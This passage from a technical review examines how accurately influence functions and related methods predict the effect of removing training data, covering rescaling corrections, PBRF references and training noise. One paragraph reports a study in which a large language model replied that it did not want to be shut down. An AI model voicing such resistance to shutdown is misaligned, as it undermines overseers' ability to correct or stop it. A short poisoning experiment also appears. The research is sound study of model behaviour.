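where $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of example $i$'s loss. In logistic regression this only requires dividing each example's influence by $1-h_i$, with

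$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

Computing each leverage takes one multiplication of a vector by the inverse Hessian, so it needs no further inversion. The extra running time was negligible in all of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments.

In the ten-feature model, every point has an influence of $-1/121$ and a leverage of 1/11, so its rescaled score is $-1/110$. This corrects the prediction for ten scattered points but not for a cluster:

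| Estimated change in test prediction | One point per feature | Ten points from one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.0826 | −0.0826 |
| RIF | −0.0909 | −0.0909 |
| Newton step, which equals the refit | −0.0909 | −0.909 |

RIF removes the curvature of one example at a time and restores it before moving to the next. Because it never accounts for the cluster's combined curvature, it predicts only a tenth of the cluster's actual effect.

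Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore need an assumption about pairs of examples to prove that RIF is close to a Newton step. They call it cross-sample incoherence. For logistic regression, it requires two small numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ such that, for all pairs of different examples,

$$\sqrt{\beta_i\beta_j}\,\left|x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j\right|\le\delta
\quad\text{and}\quad
\sqrt{\beta_i}\,\left|x_i^\top H^{-1}g_j\right|\le\varepsilon ,$$

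where $\beta_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. The first quantity is like a leverage shared between two examples. When it is near zero, removing one of them hardly alters the curvature in the direction of the other.

Their theorem also uses $C_R=1/(1-h_{\max})$, where $h_{\max}$ is the highest leverage of any example. For groups of up to $1/(2\delta C_R)$ examples, the gap between the RIF and Newton predictions, with the measured quantity treated as linear, is at most

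$$k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)\,(\varepsilon+C_R\,C_\ell\,\delta).$$

$\eta$ bounds how strongly the measured quantity depends on the direction of any one example, and $C_\ell$ now bounds the size of a gradient after scaling by $H^{-1/2}$. In the ten-feature model, two points from the same feature give $\delta=1/11$, and $C_R$ is 1.1. The theorem therefore covers groups of up to five points, but not the cluster of ten.

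For high-dimensional data, the guarantee for RIF can cover much larger groups than an earlier one for ordinary influence functions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that when $k$ of $n$ examples are removed from a linear regression on random data with $d$ features, RIF stays close to the Newton step as long as $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt d$. The earlier guarantee, by Giordano and colleagues, requires $k$ to be below about $n/d^2$. With 9,600 examples and 2,048 features, the first limit is about 212 examples and the second is about 0.002, so the earlier guarantee does not cover removing even one example.

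### Tests on high-dimensional data

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared influence functions, RIF and Newton steps with refits on five datasets. In each case they trained a logistic regression on fixed features:

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Tell natural from artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Tell cats from dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
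| AutoTruck | Tell cars from trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Detect spam emails | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |

For each way of choosing groups, they removed 40 groups, each containing 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training set. Some groups were random, and others consisted of the examples closest to a randomly chosen one, either on a single feature or in overall distance. They also ranked examples by their influence on test predictions or test loss and removed a random half of the top $2k$.

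In plots of test prediction, test loss and self-loss, the RIF and Newton-step estimates were nearly always close to the actual effects, while the ordinary influence function's estimates were usually too small. RIF was also accurate on CatDog, where the ordinary influence function failed to rank the groups correctly, but on ESC-50 RIF had visible errors too.

This success with clustered groups is consistent with the ten-feature model. In a dataset with thousands of features, even similar photographs usually differ in some direction that few other photographs cover, so each supplies some curvature of its own. Exact duplicates don't differ in any direction. If two identical photographs supply almost all the curvature in their direction, each has a leverage $h$ just under 1/2. RIF then roughly doubles their scores, but the Newton factor for removing both is $1/(1-2h)$, which can be enormous.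 Tests on groups of neighbours therefore do not show that RIF can accurately predict the effect of removing a supplier's data when it contains many copies of the same record.

Further experiments varied dimension and regularisation and measured self-loss. On random subsets of 40,000 film reviews, RIF and the influence function made nearly the same predictions when there were far more reviews than features. RIF was much more accurate than the influence function on smaller subsets, although it also made errors on the smallest. On Dogfish, RIF was accurate at every regularisation strength tested, while the influence function was accurate only under strong regularisation.

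They also tested an artificial data-poisoning attack. They added a test photograph of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label, then predicted how removing it would change the model's output on that photograph. The influence function underestimated the effect, while RIF came much closer. RIF is the same as a Newton step when only one example is removed, so this experiment tests only the leverage correction. They do not expect RIF to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

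Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that RIF also explains why influence functions rank groups well but underestimate their effects. Every rescaling factor $1/(1-h_i)$ is above 1. If the factors are similar across examples, the influence estimates are roughly proportional to the more accurate RIF estimates.

This explanation is convincing for datasets with many features per example, but it cannot account for much of the underestimation on Diabetes. The leverages in a logistic regression add up to at most the number of parameters, so with 127 features and 20,000 patients they average no more than about 0.6 per cent, and rescaling for leverages that small barely changes the scores. When Koh and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the patients, most of the underestimation must have come from ignoring the curvature that the removed patients contributed together.

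### How the errors grow with group size and dimension

Rubinstein and Hopkins separated these two sources of error in their 2026 paper. Earlier proofs generally assumed that the curvature of the training loss stays above some minimum across a wide range of parameters. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this assumption, because its curvature shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ restores the minimum, but the bounds contain $1/\lambda^3$, which is large for the weak penalties used in practice. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that a typical earlier bound would grow with the dataset under the penalty that theory recommends for test accuracy.

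Their own theorem assumes sufficient curvature only near the Newton step, and a Hessian that changes slowly on the way there. Under these conditions, if the loss is convex, the refitted parameters must lie close to the Newton estimate. Better bounds are useful in machine unlearning, where developers try to remove an example's effect without refitting the model and add random noise to mask the remaining error. A tighter bound on that error lets them add less noise.

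To see how the errors scale, Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression with normally distributed features, where $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt n$. The table gives the size of the errors in the parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Quantity | Random group, on average | Worst group of size $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step's distance from the refit | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
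| Influence function's distance from the Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

For random groups, dividing the second row by the first gives $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$. The Newton step is therefore clearly more accurate when the group size $k$ is much smaller or much larger than the number of features $d$, but not when the two are similar. With 100 features and one removed example, the ratio is about 10. For the worst groups, the Newton step is clearly more accurate only when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. For larger $k$, both errors grow as $k^2/n^2$.

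The average formula is easier to interpret relative to the size of the effect. Removing $k$ random examples typically moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$ in this setting. Dividing the influence function's distance from the Newton step by this movement gives a relative error of about

$$\frac{k}{n}+\frac{d}{n}.$$

The first term is the share of the training set removed, which is also roughly the share of curvature lost when the group is random. The second is the average leverage. RIF corrects for the second term but not the first, so Rubinstein and Hopkins propose multiplying its estimate by $n/(n-k)$. They call the result a doubly rescaled influence function (DRIF).

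The extra factor matters most for large random groups. Removing a random half of the ten-feature model's training points changes the test prediction by −0.891 on average. The influence function predicts −0.413, RIF −0.455, and DRIF −0.909. DRIF's predictions are twice as large as RIF's here, but the two methods have the same LDS because the factor is the same for every group of a given size.

Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that DRIF stays about as close to the Newton step as the Newton step is to the refit, for random and worst-case groups. RIF has the same guarantee for worst-case groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins also removed random groups from the film reviews and from a set of 65,536 artificial examples with 512 features, then refitted the models. Newton steps and DRIF were much more accurate than influence functions and RIF, especially for larger groups.

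Even the worst-case guarantees assume normally distributed features. A dataset drawn that way has no duplicates or tight clusters, so its worst group is much less extreme than a cluster of ten points that supplies nearly all the curvature in one direction. For that cluster, the extra factor of $100/90$ only changes the prediction from −0.0909 to −0.101.

### Corrections that use the structure of a group

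A full Newton step can handle a cluster, but it requires a new inverse for every group. Choi and colleagues developed an approximation that needs less computation because it works with a few directions instead of every parameter. They split the removed group into clusters with similar gradients and compute the influence estimate $\Delta_r$ for each cluster. They then multiply each estimate by a weight $\alpha_r$ and add the results. Without the weights, the sum would be the ordinary influence estimate.

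For logistic regression, their weights minimise

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top(H-H_S)\Delta-g^\top\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\sum_r\alpha_r\Delta_r .$$

If $\Delta$ could be any vector, the minimum would be the Newton step. Restricting $\Delta$ to a weighted sum of two cluster estimates leaves only the two weights to find.

The earlier sign-reversal example shows why one weight may not be enough. When we removed ten points of one feature and five of another, the influence function predicted a rise of 0.041, but the actual change was a fall of 0.682. The best single weight for the whole group is 5.5, which increases the predicted rise to 0.227, even further from the actual change. With one cluster per feature, the weights are 11 and 11/6, and the prediction is exact.

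For random groups containing 30 per cent of the Dogfish training data, a single weight improved on the influence function, with a median $R^2$ against $y=x$ of 0.891. Using two clusters raised this to 0.945 and reduced the typical error from about 33 to 23 per cent of the standard deviation of the reference effects. The influence function already ranked these groups accurately, so the correction mainly improved the predicted size of the effects.

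They also found that the influence function's squared error tended to be larger for groups whose members had more varied scores. A total near zero can come from members that all have little effect, or from large positive and negative effects that cancel. In the second case, a modest error in the size of either the positive or the negative effects can change the total considerably.

The improvement on Dogfish was measured against the PBRF using random groups, so it is not direct evidence of better agreement with refits, especially for the concentrated removals where a correction matters most. The corrected estimate is no longer additive, and finding the weights requires the curvature of each removed group. Simplifying the clustering reduced one step from 59.4 seconds to 0.277 seconds on an MNIST network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

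Clustering can also make ordinary influence estimates faster to compute. In *Clustered Influence Functions*, Badó and Fenech (2026) cluster the gradients of the training examples, multiply the inverse Hessian by each cluster's average gradient once, and store the results. For any group, they then add up the stored vectors, weighting each by the number of group members in that cluster. Looser clusters and less precise inverse-Hessian products both increase the approximation error.

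For 150 groups of CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the computation for ResNet-18, a common image network, from 75.0 hours to 5.4 hours. The reported rank correlation was 0.75, and it rose to 0.94 with 50 clusters. But the method approximates the influence function, so it also tends to underestimate group effects. With one cluster per feature in the ten-feature model, it would still predict −0.0826 for the ten clustered points.

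Heo and colleagues correct a different part of the error, the curvature of the measured quantity $f$. They keep the influence function's estimate of the parameter change, $\Delta_{\text{inf}}$, and predict

$$\nabla f^\top\Delta_{\text{inf}}+\tfrac12\,\Delta_{\text{inf}}^\top\,\nabla^2 f\,\Delta_{\text{inf}} .$$

The second term is a sum over pairs of removed examples. For binary logistic regression, the contribution of examples $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

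$$(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,x_a^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla^2 f\,H^{-1}x_b ,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y$ is the true label, 0 or 1. The first two factors have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ. If $f$ is a test loss, removing two similar examples with the same label therefore raises it by more than the sum of their separate effects, because neither remains to replace the other.

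This correction does not fix the underestimate of the parameter change. For a linear model's test prediction, $\nabla^2 f$ is zero, so the correction has no effect. If we measure the ten-feature model's test loss with a correct output of 10, removing the cluster raises the loss by 1.240. The influence function predicts an increase of 0.075, and the correction raises this prediction only to 0.079.

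Even so, the extra term greatly improved the rankings in Heo and colleagues' retraining tests on groups of similar examples. Their estimator had the highest Spearman correlation for all six combinations of dataset and model, up to 0.67 above that of the influence function. One likely reason is that they measured average test loss. Training brings the gradient of the average training loss close to zero, and the gradient of the average test loss may also be small, which would make the curvature term relatively important. These tests compared only rankings, so they don't show that the predicted sizes were right.

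A more obvious remedy would be to extend the influence function's straight-line estimate of the parameter change to second order. For $k$ copies of one point, the correct Newton factor is

$$\frac1{1-kh}=1+kh+(kh)^2+\dots$$

The influence function keeps only the first term of the series, and a second-order estimate keeps the first two. For the cluster of ten, the second-order estimate is 1.91, while the full series sums to 11, because the series converges slowly when $kh$ is close to 1. Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order method for groups in 2020, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in their retraining tests. They attribute the instability to non-convex training, where the trained parameters need not change smoothly as the weight on the removed examples decreases.

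## Why do predictions and refits disagree for neural networks?

Unlike a penalised logistic regression, a neural network can end training at many different sets of parameters, and developers often stop training early. A prediction can therefore disagree with a refit because of either the formula or the way the experimenter ran the refit.

In 2020, Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on networks of increasing size and concluded that the estimates were fragile. They began with the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers, because the network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

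Predictions were mostly less accurate for larger networks. On MNIST, the correlation between predictions and refits for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Weight decay also helped less reliably than the Iris result suggested. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

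For most of these refits, Basu and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, removed one example and continued training from the parameters the network had already reached. For the larger networks, this took 6 per cent as many steps as the original training. They compared this shortcut with refits from scratch and found similar parameters and correlations.

The shortcut worked badly on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the network for two more passes through the full dataset, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of leaving out one photograph.

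In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano and colleagues argued that the test may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. Their version was easier, though, because they refitted only the last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a standard classifier is a logistic regression, so their result doesn't show that width and depth have no effect when the whole network is refitted.

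Epifano and colleagues also found low correlations on larger networks. When they continued training without one example, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. An influence function describes small movements around that minimum, so it cannot be expected to predict such a refit. They acknowledged that they could not tell exactly where the procedure fails.

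### Five sources of disagreement

In 2022, Bae and colleagues investigated this disagreement by converting an ordinary refit into an influence estimate in five steps and measuring how much the network's outputs changed at each one. The ten-feature model can illustrate all five steps.

The first source of disagreement is where the refit starts. A cold start trains from the original initial parameters, while a warm start continues from the trained ones. Suppose that the ten-feature model has no penalty and that training starts from zero, so every parameter rises to 1. If all ten points of one feature are then removed, no remaining data affect that feature's parameter, so a cold start leaves it at 0 and a warm start leaves it at 1. The influence function predicts no change, because the model fitted the ten points perfectly and their gradients are zero. Its prediction therefore matches the warm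 start but misses the cold start's change from 1 to 0. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many directions in parameter space that the data likewise don't determine.

The next change was damping, the constant that Koh and Liang added to the Hessian's diagonal. Damping keeps the parameters closer to their trained values. In the ten-feature model with its usual penalty, removing one point lowers a parameter by 1/110. A damping constant of 10 would reduce this change to 1/220.

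Unfinished training causes a different problem. Suppose training stops when each parameter has reached only 0.5. If we then remove one point and finish training, that point's parameter rises to 0.9. Almost all of this rise comes from the extra training, since the parameter would have reached 0.909 with all the data. Basu and colleagues had encountered the same problem on ImageNet.

The remaining two sources are errors in the calculation. Linearisation error comes from assuming that the parameters keep moving at their initial rate, which made the first prediction for the ten-feature model 9 per cent too small. Solver error arises because inverting the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation. A common algorithm called LiSSA approximates the inverse with a series. To find 1/11, for example, it could add up

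$$\tfrac1{20}\left(1+0.45+0.45^2+\dots\right).$$

Three terms of the series give 0.083 instead of 0.091. Directions with little curvature need many more terms, so stopping early has an effect similar to extra damping.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. This table gives the average distance between a network's outputs on the training data before and after each of the five changes. The scale of the outputs differs between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

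| Model and data | Starting point | Damping | Unfinished training | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
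| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The starting point, damping and unfinished training account for most of the disagreement. Unfinished training was the largest source for the transformer, which was trained for only ten passes over the data because it soon overfitted. In tests on a fully connected network, stronger weight decay reduced the discrepancy from every source. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the gap due to damping itself.

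The linearisation error is tiny when a single example is removed. When Bae and colleagues removed 10 to 90 per cent of the training set, the error rose sharply, and the effect of the starting point also grew. Predictions for convex models underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples, and this is therefore still a problem for neural networks.

The distances also don't show how much each source changes the ranking of training examples. If extra training shifts the outputs by the same amount whichever example is missing, it produces a large distance but doesn't change the ranking.

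### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues proposed a different reference for neural networks, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and let $h_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on training example $i$. The PBRF for removing a group $S$ is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\sum_i D_i\big(h_i(\theta),h_i(\hat\theta)\big)\;-\;\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 .$$

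The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. If $L_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, the Bregman divergence between a new output $y$ and the original output $\hat y$ is

$$D_i(y,\hat y)=L_i(y)-L_i(\hat y)-\nabla L_i(\hat y)^\top(y-\hat y).$$

For half the squared error, this is $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$. This term uses the network's own outputs as targets in place of the correct answers, so minimizing it does not improve the network's fit any further. The second term subtracts the loss on the removed examples, which pushes the network to fit them less well. The third is the damping term, with strength $\gamma$.

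With nothing removed, the minimum is at $\hat\theta$ even if training stopped early. An influence function can therefore start from there. The parameters initially move at the rate

$$(G+\gamma I)^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the summed gradient of the removed examples and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes the matrix invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF. That is true of an infinitesimal change in weight, but complete removal still involves a linearisation error.

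The table shows how the PBRF differs from a refit when one point is removed from the training data of the ten-feature model that stopped training at 0.5. The penalty counts as an artificial data point, as before, and the table leaves out damping.

| Method | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.045 |
| PBRF | −0.050 |
| Train again from zero for the same length of time | −0.036 |
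| Finish training with and without the point, then subtract | −0.009 |
| Finish training without the point | +0.400 |

The influence function's prediction of −0.045 is within 10 per cent of the PBRF, but it is five times the point's effect on a fully trained model. A half-trained model still fits the point badly, so the point has a large gradient. Whether the prediction is good depends on which of the other four numbers the user wants to predict.

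Bae and colleagues found a similar contrast in real networks. They compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with each kind of reference and obtained these Spearman correlations:

| Network and data | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
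| AlexNet, MNIST | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13, MNIST | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions agree much better with the PBRF, though not always closely. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation was 0.93 but the Spearman correlation was 0.52, so the influence function seems to have predicted the large effects better than the order of the small ones.

The refit results are less conclusive than they look. With only 20 removals, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about 5% of the time. Removing single random examples is also a very hard test for neural networks, as Deng and colleagues' benchmark showed. Finally, Bae and colleagues ran their cold starts for 50% longer than the original training, whereas a developer would probably refit with the original schedule.

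### Does the PBRF match what users want to know?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people assumed, so they are not necessarily fragile. They argue that the usual applications, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, don't depend on the exact result of a refit.

They tested this by giving random labels to 10 per cent of a set of MNIST training images, then ranking every image by its estimated effect on its own loss. The top 20 per cent of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, and the influence function performed similarly. This supports their claim for finding label errors. But they compared the two rankings only with a random order, and mislabelled images tend to have a high loss anyway, so the experiment doesn't show that finding label errors requires an influence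 function.

A critic can reply that users want to know the effect of refitting. Sindlinger and colleagues still introduced influence functions in 2026 as an approximation to retraining from scratch without an example. The developer with five suppliers wants to know how the next model would perform without supplier D, but the PBRF describes a model that has already learned from D's data and stays close to what it learned. In the ten-feature model without a penalty, removing all the points of one feature changes nothing under the PBRF, but in a model that had never seen those points, the feature's parameter would be 0 instead of 1. The PBRF would be equally misleading for a hospital that wants to know whether an error would have occurred without certain patients' records.

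The same problem affects claims about where a language model's behaviour comes from. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one case, the researchers looked for the training text that most favoured a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For the largest model, the top result was a story in which an AI named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay.

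If the estimate is accurate for the PBRF, giving that story slightly more weight now would make the reply more likely, but the model might still have replied the same way if the story had never been in its training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the effect of training a neural network without an example. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations of the network during training, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures the training process. Their comparison with the PBRF can therefore validate their calculations but not establish what caused the model's behaviour.

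Later papers have adopted much of Bae and colleagues' diagnosis. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the starting point, damping and unfinished training as the main sources of unreliability, and builds its method on the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical remedy for the poor performance of influence functions. Using the PBRF as the reference makes it easier to check the calculation, but does not make the same estimates better at predicting refits.

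### Further training as a third reference

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective chosen to be close to influence functions. They consider someone who has downloaded a trained model and has its training data but cannot repeat the original training. That person cannot measure how much an example contributed to the model, but can train the finished model further to measure how sensitive it is to the example.

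The procedure continues training from the final parameters twice, once with all the data and once without example $i$. If $\theta^{+}$ and $\theta^{+}_{-i}$ are the resulting parameters, the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta^{+}_{-i})-f(\theta^{+})\right].$$

The subtraction removes the effect of extra training, and the average is taken over different random orders of the data. In the half-trained ten-feature model, this gives −0.009 if training continues to the end. For a convex model with a single minimum, continuing training to the end gives the same result as refitting.

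Bae and colleagues had tried a similar subtraction, without the averaging. Ordinary warm starts had a Pearson correlation with influence estimates of 0.21 on MNIST and 0.44 on the Energy dataset, and the subtraction raised these to 0.73 and 0.92. Much of the disagreement between warm starts and influence estimates therefore came from the extra training, although the PBRF still matched the estimates more closely.

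Wei and colleagues used further training to test eight attribution methods on six datasets, averaging over 100 random orders. They scored agreement with cosine similarity, which resembles Pearson's correlation but does not subtract the averages. The simplest method, the dot product of the training and test gradients, often agreed very well at first but became less accurate as training continued. This makes sense because the first step of gradient descent follows the gradient, while curvature affects the result only over many steps.

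The more exact influence functions, which use curvature, were steadier. Their agreement often held or improved with more training, but never reached the highest scores of the gradient dot product. All the methods predicted the effects of further training less accurately for an image classifier and for BERT, a language model, than for small networks on tabular data. The BERT test took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, so using further training as a substitute for refitting can still take a lot of compute.

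On two of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues also refitted the networks from scratch, leaving out one example at a time. The scores from all the gradient-based methods were nearly uncorrelated with the results, so agreement with further training is weak evidence that a method can predict a refit. Researchers also have to judge how much further training to do, because too little may have no measurable effect and too much may produce a model that is no longer close to the original.

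In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) studied how long the predictions remain valid and proved that the influence formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is zero at the original parameters, slightly reweighting the data creates another zero-gradient point nearby. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

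Two training runs on slightly different data can also drift apart. Once their parameters differ, their gradients differ too, and each step may widen the gap in proportion to its current size. Schioppa and colleagues bounded the distance between the runs by

$$C\,\varepsilon\,s\left(1+e^{2As}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the change in an example's weight and $s$ is the sum of the learning rates, which set the size of each step. $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. An influence function needs the distance to stay roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and over a long run the exponential can make it far too large for that.

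The bound is pessimistic, but the distance did grow exponentially when BERT and a ResNet were trained further with extra weight on 16 examples. The measured growth rates were 30 to 130 per unit of $s$. At a rate of 30, increasing $s$ by 0.1 multiplies the distance by about 20.

They then lowered the weight of single training examples and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss as training continued. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and also declined. They fixed the order of the data and the other random choices, so differences in those choices cannot explain the decline. Wei and colleagues' influence functions stayed accurate for longer, perhaps because averaging over many runs cancelled some of the drift.

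Schioppa and colleagues conclude that it is incorrect to evaluate influence functions by retraining from scratch. That is reasonable if influence functions are meant only to predict the next few training steps, but refitting is still the right test when someone uses them to predict what a model would be like without certain data.

They also proposed a use that needs only a short-term prediction. To correct a wrong answer, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer and trained the model on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples that had the same wrong label. For the ResNet, whose influence scores were less accurate, the success rate was only about 2 per cent higher on average.

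## How much does training randomness distort the test?

The random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, can change a neural network's outputs considerably. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10 with different random choices. The networks were all about 90 per cent accurate, but any two disagreed on an average of 10.7 per cent of the test images.

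A single refit without some examples shows the effect of removing them plus noise. Suppose removing them lowers the margin on a test image by 0.1 on average, and the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between one run with the examples and one run without them has a standard deviation of 0.42, so it has the wrong sign about 41 per cent of the time. It would take 72 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

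Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, examined how often this noise hides the effect of a single example. They trained small networks on 150 MNIST images and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, few enough to measure how removing each training image changed the loss on each test image. This gave 135,000 training-test pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. They compared 50 models trained with each image against 50 trained without it, taking five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then tested whether the average effect differed from zero. A low p-value means that noise alone would rarely produce such a large average effect.

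| What varied between runs | Mean p-value, MNIST | Mean p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Composition of the training batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Only the MNIST network with fixed initial weights had effects that could usually be distinguished from the noise. The average p-value of 0.692 suggests that the test was too strict, since the average should be about 0.5 even if no training image has any effect. Pairs with a reliable effect were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on these pairs, but finding them requires the repeated training that attribution is supposed to avoid.

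Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the leave-one-out test is "not broken, just noisy". They found that common attribution methods can closely approximate the distribution of outputs across models refit without one example. This is weak evidence that the methods are accurate, because removing one example hardly changes the distribution, so a method that predicted no change would also come close.

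### Error that no method can remove

Ilyas and Engstrom split the prediction error into two parts. Let $f$ be the output of one refit on a given training set and $\hat f$ the predicted output. Averaged over the random choices in training, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the prediction and the average refit. It is called the reducible error because a better attribution method can make it smaller. The second term is the variance between refits on the same data. It does not contain $\hat f$, so no attribution method can reduce it.

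One way to reduce this variance is to average the outputs of several refits with different seeds. The average estimates what the training procedure would typically produce without the removed data. The developer with five suppliers needs this estimate because the next model will be trained with new random choices.

The other way is to fix every random choice, which makes the second term zero. A removed example keeps its place in the training order but gets a weight of zero. The test then shows how one particular model would have turned out without the example. A hospital would want to know this about an error its model has already made.

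The average effect of removing a record can be quite different from its effect on an individual model. If removing the record raises the output by 1 for half of all seeds and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the output changes in every run. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a method that perfectly predicted the effect on individual models would also predict the average effect, since one could average its predictions over seeds. However, predicting the average perfectly may not be enough to predict the effect on an individual model.

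Setting a seed does not fix every random choice in training. Summers and Dinneen found that tiny random differences in a low-level software library's calculations alone made networks disagree on 10.5 per cent of test images. Eliminating these differences slowed the library by about 15 per cent. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent caused nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined.

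This sensitivity also makes the effect on a single model harder to interpret. Schioppa and colleagues found that training runs on slightly different data can diverge, so the refitted network may differ from the original as much as one trained with a new seed. The measured effect would be correct for that run, but removing an unrelated example might have changed the output just as much.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical training noise and slightly changed the weights of one. Early in training, changing as little as one weight reliably sent the two copies to different solutions. The same change had much less effect later, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones.

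Ilyas and Engstrom's single-model method, MAGIC, requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights given to training examples. If it doesn't, they suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as a fixed starting point. The method then cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps. This initial phase may also be too short for some networks. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, accuracy varied nearly as much between runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data as between runs that differed from the start.

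Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how removing training data changes the whole distribution of outputs across runs. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Neither the average effect nor the LDS, the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and refitted outputs, would reveal this increase in variation.

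### How noise lowers the correlation

Vary and colleagues worked out how much training noise lowers the LDS. For one test example, let $G$ be the predicted output for a random subset of the training data and $F$ the average output over all possible refits on that subset. The experimenter refits with $R$ seeds and observes

$$\bar f=F+\bar\varepsilon ,$$

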